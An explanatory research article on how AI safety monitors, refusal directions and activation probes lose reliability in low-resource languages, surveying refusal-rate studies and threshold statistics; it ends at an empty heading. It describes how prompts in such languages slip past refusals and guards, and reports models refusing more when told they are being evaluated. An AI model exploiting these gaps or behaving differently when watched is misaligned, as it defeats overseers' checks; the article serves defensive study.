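# Do safety monitors calibrated in English stay reliable in low-resource languages?

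## How a monitor's score and threshold can fail in a new language

A safety monitor is any component of an AI system that scores a request, an answer or an action and uses the score to trigger a refusal, a block, an alarm or human review. Companies that run large language models often use several monitors at once, because training alone does not make a model refuse every harmful request. Developers build and test most monitors in English. They also use English data to choose the threshold, which is the score above which the monitor acts. A monitor whose threshold was chosen this way is "calibrated in English".

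A monitor may start scoring text in a low-resource language, one with little text and few tools available for training models, before anyone has checked its scores in that language. All the scores may shift up or down together, which leaves the English threshold in the wrong place. Setting a new threshold fixes this. Harmful and harmless inputs may instead get scores so similar that no threshold separates them, in which case a better monitor is needed.

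### From an input to an alarm

The first monitor is the model itself, which has learned in training to refuse harmful requests. It doesn't output a score when it refuses, but researchers can compute one from its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) averaged the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separately, then took the direction *v* from the harmless average to the harmful one. The harmfulness score of a prompt *x* with activation *h*(*x*) is *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*, which increases the further the activation lies along *v*. The model tends to refuse prompts with high scores, as if it had a threshold.

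A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on a model's activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The guards in Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) receive a text and a policy and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates the policy. The score is essentially P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), where P is the probability the guard assigns to each answer. The guard in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes out a numeric risk score instead. Google limited the topics for *ShieldGemma*'s synthetic training data to English.

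An agent guard is a model that judges whether an AI agent's next action, such as sending an email or a bank transfer, is safe before the agent carries it out. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) compared nineteen guards in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. Most of the guards judged whether the user's request was malicious, whether a third party was attacking, and how harmful the action was. The researchers combined these three answers into one score and blocked any action that scored 0.5 or above.

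Confidence gates work the other way round, sending an answer to a person when its score is low. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, studied gates that accept a model's answer when its probability is at least 0.9. One test request was for a voice assistant to tell the time. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna picked the right meaning in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so the gate accepted the English answer but sent the correct Swahili and Javanese answers to a person.

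Apart from the reversed sign in the gate, the rule is always to compute *s*(*x*) and act if it exceeds a threshold τ. The language of the input can change *s*(*x*) but not τ, which was fixed earlier on a particular set of data.

Developers choose τ in a way that ties it closely to those data. Kramár and colleagues tried thresholds on a validation set and kept the one with the smallest weighted sum of errors. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. The first weight is much larger because they wanted the probe to almost never fire on ordinary requests. Different weights, or validation prompts with different scores, would have given a different τ.

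### Error rates and probability calibration

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising the threshold never raises either rate and usually lowers both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge the score apart from any threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes that the area does not depend on any one operating point. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence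 that the threshold in use is a good one.

Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem with prompt length rather than language. They trained probes and set their thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). One probe, which took a weighted average over the tokens, missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones, and it flagged none of the long harmless prompts. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens instead caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Neither threshold suited long inputs, but error rates at a single cutoff can't show whether a different threshold would have.

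Probability calibration is a separate matter, despite the shared word. It concerns whether a stated confidence agrees with actual accuracy. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should turn out correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *n* predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin *B*, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

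ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *n*) × |accuracy(*B*) − confidence(*B*)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, and another 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

A model's confidence can match its accuracy less closely when the language changes. Across the 25 models in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 0.4 points in English, but the study's measure of miscalibration outside English reached 3.5 points in Swahili and 2.7 in Thai and Tamil. A threshold can be unfair even when confidence is well calibrated. If a model is less accurate in Swahili than in English, and correspondingly less confident, its expected calibration error (ECE) can be the same in both languages while it clears a fixed threshold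 far less often in Swahili. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in gpt-6-luna. Its ECE showed no detectable difference between English and any other language, but its coverage, the share of requests that the gate handles without a person, fell as much as 32 points below English.

### Which languages count as low-resource

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found limited consensus on which languages qualify. Studies of safety monitors mostly use one of two criteria.

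The older one comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes. The paper measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task) by the number of entries in two large catalogues of datasets.

| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
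|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Much text on the web, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
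| 5 | Large amounts of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose their test languages by these classes: German and French from class 5, Turkish from class 4, and Swahili and Amharic from class 2.

The other criterion is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. Aziz and colleagues put languages above 1% in a high tier, those between 0.1% and 1% in a medium tier, and those below 0.1% in a low tier, such as Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The share stands in for how much of each language a model trained on, which developers seldom disclose. It is a rough measure because, according to Common Crawl, the figures count HTML pages by the main language that an automatic detector assigns to them, and the detector can identify only 160 languages.

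The two criteria can rank languages differently. Korean ranks above Indonesian in Joshi and colleagues' classes, but Indonesian is in the high tier and Korean in the medium tier by the Common Crawl shares in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). Bengali is medium-resource by the same shares, but MultiJail, a safety benchmark in nine languages other than English, lists it as low-resource. Any report of a finding about "low-resource languages" therefore needs to name the languages.

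A language's resource class does not track its number of speakers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, in a lower resource class (2) than Belarusian, with 5.1 million (3). Tajik, with 8.4 million, shares class 1 with Bashkir, which has 1.1 million. Joshi and colleagues describe two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. So a monitor that fails only in low-resource languages may still fail for many people.

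### A worked example of the two failures

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a monitor's scores for harmless English prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and its scores for harmful English prompts a normal distribution with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. The developer accepts a false-positive rate of 1% and so sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of harmless scores exceed. About 75% of harmful scores exceed it too. This is the two-normal model that *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* sets out for medical tests, and with equal standard deviations of 1 its formula for the area reduces to

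AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √2)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the harmful and harmless means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For English this gives Φ(3/√2), or 0.98.

Suppose the monitor is now used in another language with the English threshold. In a score shift, the harmless and harmful means both fall by 1. In this example of a loss of separation, the harmless scores stay the same while the harmful mean falls from 3 to 1.

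| Case | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Threshold | False positives | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Score shift, English threshold | −1 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Score shift, new threshold | −1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Loss of separation, English threshold | 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 0.76 |
| Loss of separation, new threshold | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 37% | 75% | 0.76 |

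After the score shift, the monitor misses most attacks, although it still ranks prompts as well as it did in English. Lowering the threshold by 1 restores its English performance. After the loss of separation, the developer can recover the English recall only by flagging 37% of harmless prompts. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, the monitor then catches about 750 attacks, as it did in English, but raises nearly 37,000 false alarms instead of about 1,000.

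Scores can also shift upwards. If both means rise by 1, recall improves to 95% but the false-positive rate goes from 1% to 9%, so the system blocks more harmless requests from speakers of that language. The AUROC within the language is still 0.98.

"Score shift" is an established term in research on bias in text classifiers. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) uses it for differences in scores between one group's texts and the rest of the data. The paper proposes AUROC measures that compare harmful cases from one group with harmless cases from the other, which can detect a shift that AUROC within one language misses. In the downward shift above, the probability that a random harmful prompt in the new language outscores a random harmless English prompt is 0.92 rather than 0.98.

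Checking a monitor only on harmless text would miss both of the failures that lower recall. In the score shift, false positives fall from 1% to 0.04%, which looks like an improvement, and in the loss of separation they do not change. Harmless text can still help correct the score shift. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, compares carrying a threshold over from one pool of data to another with a correction that replaces each score by its rank among the harmless scores in its own pool. In the invented example of a score shift, the rank correction would find the right cutoff of 1.33 without any harmful examples. In the loss of separation, it would give the same threshold as in English, 2.33, and recall would stay at 9%.

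Real scores may not be normally distributed, and both failures can occur together in one language. If the harmless mean falls to −1 and the harmful mean to 1, AUROC is 0.92 and recall at the English threshold is 9%, the same recall as in the loss-of-separation example above. Lowering the threshold to 1.33 returns the false-positive rate to 1% and raises recall to 37%, about half the English level. The developer could not have predicted how much a new threshold would help from the drop in recall alone. Estimating that requires labelled harmful and harmless examples in the language.

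Researchers who study activations disagree about how much low-resource languages shift a model's harmfulness scores and how much they reduce the separation between harmful and harmless inputs. The balance between these two failures could differ in guard models, agent guards and confidence gates.

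## How a model's own refusals change with language

In 2023, Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues each reported that language models refused fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English. Newer studies find the same in small models whose weights anyone can download. Commercial models are less consistent. Some refuse less often in low-resource languages, while others refuse least often in English. The same model can also look reliable on one set of prompts and unreliable on another.

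Across the three open models that Aziz and colleagues tested, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. In low-resource languages, the models also refused 9.8% of harmless prompts. Both rates are needed because the refusal rate for harmful prompts measures only recall.

### Commercial models in ten languages

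In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They used the 315 MultiJail prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Vietnamese, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Most models ran under four sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, counting both refusals and answers too general to act on as safe.

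The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% in the safest configuration to 28.1% in the least safe. A rate like this can have several causes. The model may refuse poorly in every language, the language may be hard for every model, or a few prompts may cause trouble in one language only. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, which test designers use to tell a student's ability apart from the difficulty of the questions. Here the model takes the place of the student, and a safe answer counts as a correct one. For prompt *i*, model *j* and language *L*, the formula is

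P(safe) = σ( α(*i*) × [ θ(*j*) + δ(*j*, *L*) − β(*i*) − γ(*L*) − τ(*i*, *L*) ] )

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

| Parameter | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How reliably the model gives safe answers in general |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer the model is in this language than in English; negative if less safe |
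| β | Prompt | How hard it is to answer the prompt safely in English |
| γ | Language | Extra difficulty of the language for all models and prompts |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, beyond the general effect of the language |
| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are all 0. As an invented example, suppose α = 2, θ = 1 and β = 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 in Swahili, the terms in the square brackets add up to 0 and the chance falls to 50%. Changing only τ to 1, or only δ to −1, would produce the same fall.

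One model's answers to one prompt aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so the method compares many models' answers to the same prompts in the same languages. If nearly every model fails on one Swahili prompt, τ rises for that prompt, and if one model fails on most Swahili prompts, that model's δ falls. As fixed points, the researchers used the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to 0. In simulations made to resemble the real data, however, between 2.5% and 27% of the prompts chosen this way did behave differently across languages, depending on how common such prompts were.

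In the formula, δ and γ affect all of a model's prompts in a language alike, so a new threshold for that language could offset them. τ varies from prompt to prompt, so no single adjustment for the language can cancel it. Zhang and colleagues found that language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variance in τ, which leaves most of it to individual prompts. But they tested only harmful prompts, so their results can't show how much harmful and harmless requests overlap.

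#### The reversal in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok's answers were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Many GPT configurations gave unsafe answers most often in Swahili or Javanese, which matches the pattern of 2023.

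The 22 cases are not all independent, because different settings of the same model tend to give similar results. For example, all four DeepSeek configurations are one model, which answered unsafely only about 3% of the time. When the researchers kept one setting per model, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English, nearly the same proportion as before.

The reversal also appeared on a second benchmark, XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than on MultiJail. The researchers take this as evidence that the reversal isn't limited to Grok or to MultiJail. It also means that a model's worst language can depend on the test prompts.

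Grok's result comes more from weak refusals in English than from strong refusals in other languages. The Grok models that don't reason before answering had an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all configurations. Even in Bengali, the language where they did best, they gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of prompts, while no configuration outside the Grok family exceeded 11.8% over all ten languages.

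A model might also seem safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, to check Grok's answers for this, and it flagged 2.2% of them. Excluding those answers changed the unsafe share by less than one percentage point in every language, and the share in English stayed at least 6 points above those in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. The check caught only obvious signs of misunderstanding, such as a statement that the model couldn't read the language or an answer unrelated to the prompt. It would have missed a vague answer from a model that had half understood the request. Still, hidden misunderstanding would have to be several times as common as the obvious kind to explain this gap.

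#### Uncertain answers and difficult prompts

The ten answers to a prompt were more often a mix of safe and unsafe in low-resource languages. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when all ten answers are safe or all are unsafe, 0.47 bits when nine of ten match, and 1 bit when they split evenly. Mean entropy was lowest in English and highest in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili. In these three languages, more prompts are close to the point where the model switches from refusing to answering, so a test that collects one answer per prompt is less reliable.

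Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%) also had the largest shares of prompts that were harder than the general effect of the language predicts. The other seven languages had 17% to 27%. Translation quality explains little of this. Its correlation with τ was about −0.10, or 1% of the variance, although bad translations account for some of the most extreme values. Prompts about theft and weapons had larger gaps than prompts about discrimination. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may transfer physical concepts between languages less well than abstract ones, but they didn't test this.

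The researchers also tried to predict answers in a language they had left out when fitting the formula. The average AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.94 when they left out random answers from all languages. Results in other languages are therefore quite useful for predicting which prompts and models will cause trouble in a new one. But AUROC measures only the ranking, so a developer who wants to know how many unsafe answers speakers of the new language will get still has to test in that language.

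#### Evidence from other languages

Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no Gemini configuration gave unsafe answers more than 11.8% of the time. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports much worse results for the same model. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. With only 14 prompts per language, a single answer changes the rate by 7 points, so the order of the four African languages is uncertain. The drop from English is still large enough to take seriously, and it occurs in languages that MultiJail doesn't include.

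Developers' own tests may also leave out low-resource languages. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of prohibited requests, with minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven are high- or medium-resource languages by Common Crawl share, so the result doesn't show whether the 2023 finding still holds for that model.

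Commercial models rarely refuse ordinary harmless questions in any language. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, counted outright refusals among 400 answers in each of nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest rates, at 1.5% in Swahili (six answers) and 2.0% in Zulu (eight answers). The overall rate was 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for o4-mini, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. Hard negatives, which are harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, would be a stricter test.

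### Open models and the refusal direction

The gaps in small open models are much larger. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. In English, Llama-3.1-8B complied with (did not refuse) 1.9% of the prompts, Qwen2.5-7B with 9.6% and Gemma-2-9B with 0.4%. In Yoruba, the rates were 82.9%, 74.0% and 56.6%. A language's resources don't explain every difference, since Llama complied with 25.0% of the prompts in Japanese but only 10.0% in Thai and 9.1% in Polish.

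Open models also let researchers look for causes in the activations. Wang and colleagues worked with the refusal direction, the direction in activation space most closely tied to whether a model refuses. They computed it like the harmfulness direction, by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, but took two steps to tie it to refusal. They first dropped the harmful prompts that the model was inclined to answer. They then repeated the subtraction at every layer and at the last few token positions, and kept the version with the greatest effect on refusal. They judged the model's inclination by a refusal score, which compares the probability that an answer starts with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry", with the probability that it starts with anything else:

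refusal score = log P(refusal word) − log P(any other word)

A positive score means that a refusal is the more likely opening. The researchers compiled a separate list of refusal words for each language.

The refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel. Wang and colleagues also strengthened refusal by adding the English direction to a model's activations while it processed harmful prompts in other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, compliance fell to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The German and Thai directions worked about as well as the English one. They concluded that the refusal direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably. They attributed failures in other languages to the model's activations, which separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English.

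#### How far the direction is universal

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, with English and Yoruba for comparison. Both studies used the silhouette score to measure how well the harmful and harmless clusters separate. Each prompt's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance to prompts of the same kind and *b* is its average distance to prompts of the other kind. The average over all prompts is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones.

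| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | Silhouette score | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

The refusal direction in Belarusian was nearly parallel to the English one, and adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance with harmful prompts in Belarusian. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model still failed to refuse more than 40% of harmful prompts after the same addition. In experiments that weakened refusal, directions from English and Belarusian worked in most other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language. Ivanova concludes that how universal a refusal direction is depends on how well the model already refuses in the language it comes from.

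The partial effect in Bashkir and Tajik could come from either failure. Adding a fixed vector raises every prompt's score along that direction by the same amount, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold. If the harmful prompts in Tajik started far below the threshold, the addition would lift only some of them over it, even if they were still well separated from harmless ones. If the harmful and harmless prompts overlapped, the addition would also make the model refuse many harmless requests. The compliance figures don't show whether this happened, because they cover only harmful prompts.

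A low silhouette score is weak evidence that no threshold would work. Silhouette scores fall along with refusal across Ivanova's languages, which seems to support a loss of separation, but Wang and colleagues' scores don't follow that pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba had a higher silhouette score than German (0.32 against 0.22), although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The score also covers all the dimensions of the activations, most of which may have nothing to do with harm. Two clusters can be wide and close together in most dimensions and still lie entirely on opposite sides of a threshold in one of them.

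At layer 30, where the English direction works best, Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01 (1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular). The similarity to English was higher at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. The model may therefore represent something relevant to refusal in these languages, but at different layers from the English mechanism.

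These results come from one model and three added languages. Ivanova translated the prompts by machine and checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps least with Bashkir. But the compliance rates in Bashkir and Tajik differ too much from the English rate for a few bad translations to explain the gap.

#### How much of the English signal remains

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the English refusal direction reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset called LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of prompts that models should refuse. LoDNA contains two versions of each prompt, a literal translation that native speakers corrected and a localised version that they reworded to fit their culture.

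The researchers computed the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, first in English (*r*_en) and then in the other language (*r*_L). The retained component is the part of *r*_L that points along *r*_en, as a percentage of the length of *r*_en:

retained component = 100% × (*r*_L · *r*_en) / (*r*_en · *r*_en)

It is 100% if the step from harmless to harmful goes as far in the English direction as it does in English, 0% if the step is perpendicular to that direction, and negative if it points the other way. At layer 16, the literal translations gave these values:

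| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve model-language pairs keep less than 10% of the English signal, and in six of them the retained component is negative. The exception is Llama in Swahili. Its cosine similarity with English is 0.46, but the retained component is smaller because the Swahili step is only about 59% as long as the English one. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

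Localising the prompts changed little. The steps for literal and localised prompts had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 in every model and language, and Swahili in Llama kept 27.7% with the localised version. Cultural wording therefore can't be the main reason the English signal is missing, at least at this layer.

A small projection on the English direction doesn't show that information about harm is absent, though Oppong and colleagues read the small percentages as evidence against a representation of harm that all languages share. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and harmful and harmless prompts differed by (1, 0) in English and by (0, 1) in Hausa. The retained component would be 0%, yet a classifier that used the second dimension could separate the Hausa prompts perfectly. One of the study's own results hints that such information exists. In Mistral, a probe trained on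 English assigned fairly high probabilities of harm to Swahili prompts, even though the retained component is −7.4%. Information missing from one layer may also be present in others, as Ivanova found with Bashkir.

The signal is also only loosely related to how often models refuse. To avoid relying on automatic judges in these languages, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. For literal prompts, this probability averaged 1.05%. Hausa had the highest average, 3.6%, although no model retained more than 1% of the English signal in Hausa. Swahili averaged 0.2%, despite the one strong result in Llama. The measure misses refusals that are worded differently, and the models often repeated themselves or switched languages, so low values may partly reflect poor generation.

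The researchers tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had explicit safety training in African languages. They note that larger models may behave differently.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size and origin account for part of the difference, but language affects commercial models too. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested small open models and commercial ones on the same 296 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each request came with a web address, and the model, acting as an agent, first decided whether to open the page and then wrote an answer.

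The four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters often failed to understand requests in the four lower-resource languages. When asked to summarise a request's aim in English, they succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in the lower-resource languages. Among the answers they gave after opening the page, 64.3% were harmful in English and 52.7% in the lower-resource languages. The estimated share of refusals stayed near 25%, so the models hadn't become more careful, but the estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The harmful share fell mainly for requests the models had misunderstood and stayed about level for those they understood.

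The four commercial models understood more and refused less. The harmful share of their answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the four lower-resource languages and 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, which have more resources. They also opened the page for 70.9% of harmful requests in the lower-resource languages, compared with 39.1% in English.

A control with harmless requests provides both recall and a false positive rate for that first decision. The commercial models declined to open the page for 60.9% of harmful requests in English and 26.7% in Igbo. For harmless requests, they declined 4.4% of the time in English and 4.7% in Igbo. A downward score shift should have reduced the rates for both harmful and harmless requests. If the scores followed the two-normal model, these figures would imply an AUROC of about 0.92 in English and 0.77 in Igbo, a clear loss of separation between the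 two kinds of request. This assumes that the skipped harmless pages were refusals. If the models skipped them for unrelated reasons, such as a failure to use the tool, a score shift alone could explain the result.

#### What counts as a failure

Nawal and colleagues' results also show how much a model's measured safety depends on the definition of failure. When a model misunderstands a harmful request and writes something useless, Ivanova counts the answer as compliance because it isn't a refusal, as do Wang and colleagues. Nawal and colleagues count it as harmless. Zhang and colleagues leave out incoherent answers, which made up less than 1% of their data. Studies of compliance can therefore make a weak model look more dangerous in a low-resource language than it is, while studies of harmful output can make it look safer.

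Some of the compliance Ivanova found in Bashkir and Tajik may be this kind of confusion. In Belarusian, compliance was about 24%, but her separate attack success rate was only 16%. Confusion can't explain all such cases, since Oppong and colleagues describe a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request.

#### Languages and models

The choice of languages matters as much as the definition. Zhang and colleagues tested Swahili, Javanese and Bengali as their low-resource languages, and those results are weak evidence about Bashkir, Tajik or Igala. Even in the single model Ivanova tested, compliance ranged from 24.7% to 92.0% across four languages that she calls low-resource.

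Open models can also refuse harmful prompts reliably outside English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Gemma-3-27B refused 91.5% of harmful prompts in Telugu and 93.0% in Kannada. Most of the evidence on refusal directions comes from Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, which are smaller and date from 2024. Larger or newer open models may not share their failures.

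#### Prompts and test conditions

The same commercial model can also behave very differently from one task to another. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave few unsafe answers, and no Claude configuration exceeded 4.4% over the ten languages. As an agent in Nawal and colleagues' study, it opened the page for 21.3% of harmful requests in English, 44.9% in Swahili and 77.4% in Igbo. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because opening a page does less harm than giving a dangerous answer. But a developer who had tested only the model's replies to short questions in Swahili would not have known that its tool use changes.

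Even a note about the purpose of the conversation can change refusal rates. Garg and colleagues placed different notes before the same prompts, writing each note in the prompt's language. When the note described the conversation as a formal safety evaluation, refusals of harmful prompts rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the five Indian languages and by 10.6 points in English. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English.

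The note acted somewhat like a lower threshold, but it increased false positives more outside English. It also closed the average gap between English and the Indian languages in refusals of harmful requests. If a model can detect that it is being tested, a developer may therefore find no difference between the languages, even though in ordinary use the model refuses fewer harmful requests in Hindi or Tamil than in English.

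## Probes that read harmfulness from a model's activations

A model's activations may encode that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. If this happens in low-resource languages, a probe that reads those activations could flag harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Aziz and colleagues (2026) found that a probe built from high-resource languages still separates harmful from harmless prompts in languages such as Swahili and Amharic, although its threshold has to change. But in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) found that much of the separation disappears when the harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones.

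### How to build a probe and use it in another language

The developer starts with sets of harmful and harmless prompts, usually in English. The model processes each prompt without writing an answer, and the developer saves the activation at the prompt's last token in one layer. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, this activation is a list of 3,584 numbers.

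The simplest probe is the harmfulness direction itself. The developer takes the difference between the average harmful activation (μ_harmful) and the average harmless one (μ_harmless) and divides it by its length:

*v* = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Because *v* now has length 1, the score *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v* is the activation's position along the line from harmless to harmful.

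Logistic regression learns a separate weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant *b*:

P(harmful) = σ( *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b* )

Training chooses the probe weights that make the training labels most probable, so the probe can ignore activations that vary for reasons unrelated to harm. The probe can also fit the training data too closely. Balani and Panda had 450 prompts and thousands of weights, so many different sets of weights would have fitted those prompts perfectly. They therefore penalised large weights and measured English performance by cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the prompts and scoring the remaining fifth.

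The developer must also choose a layer. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most. This was layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 20 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Balani and Panda chose the layer with the highest AUROC in English.

To test the probe in another language, researchers translate the prompts, compute new activations and apply the same direction or weights. If AUROC falls, either the probe fits the new language less well or the translation has changed the prompts' meaning.

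### Separation in 23 languages

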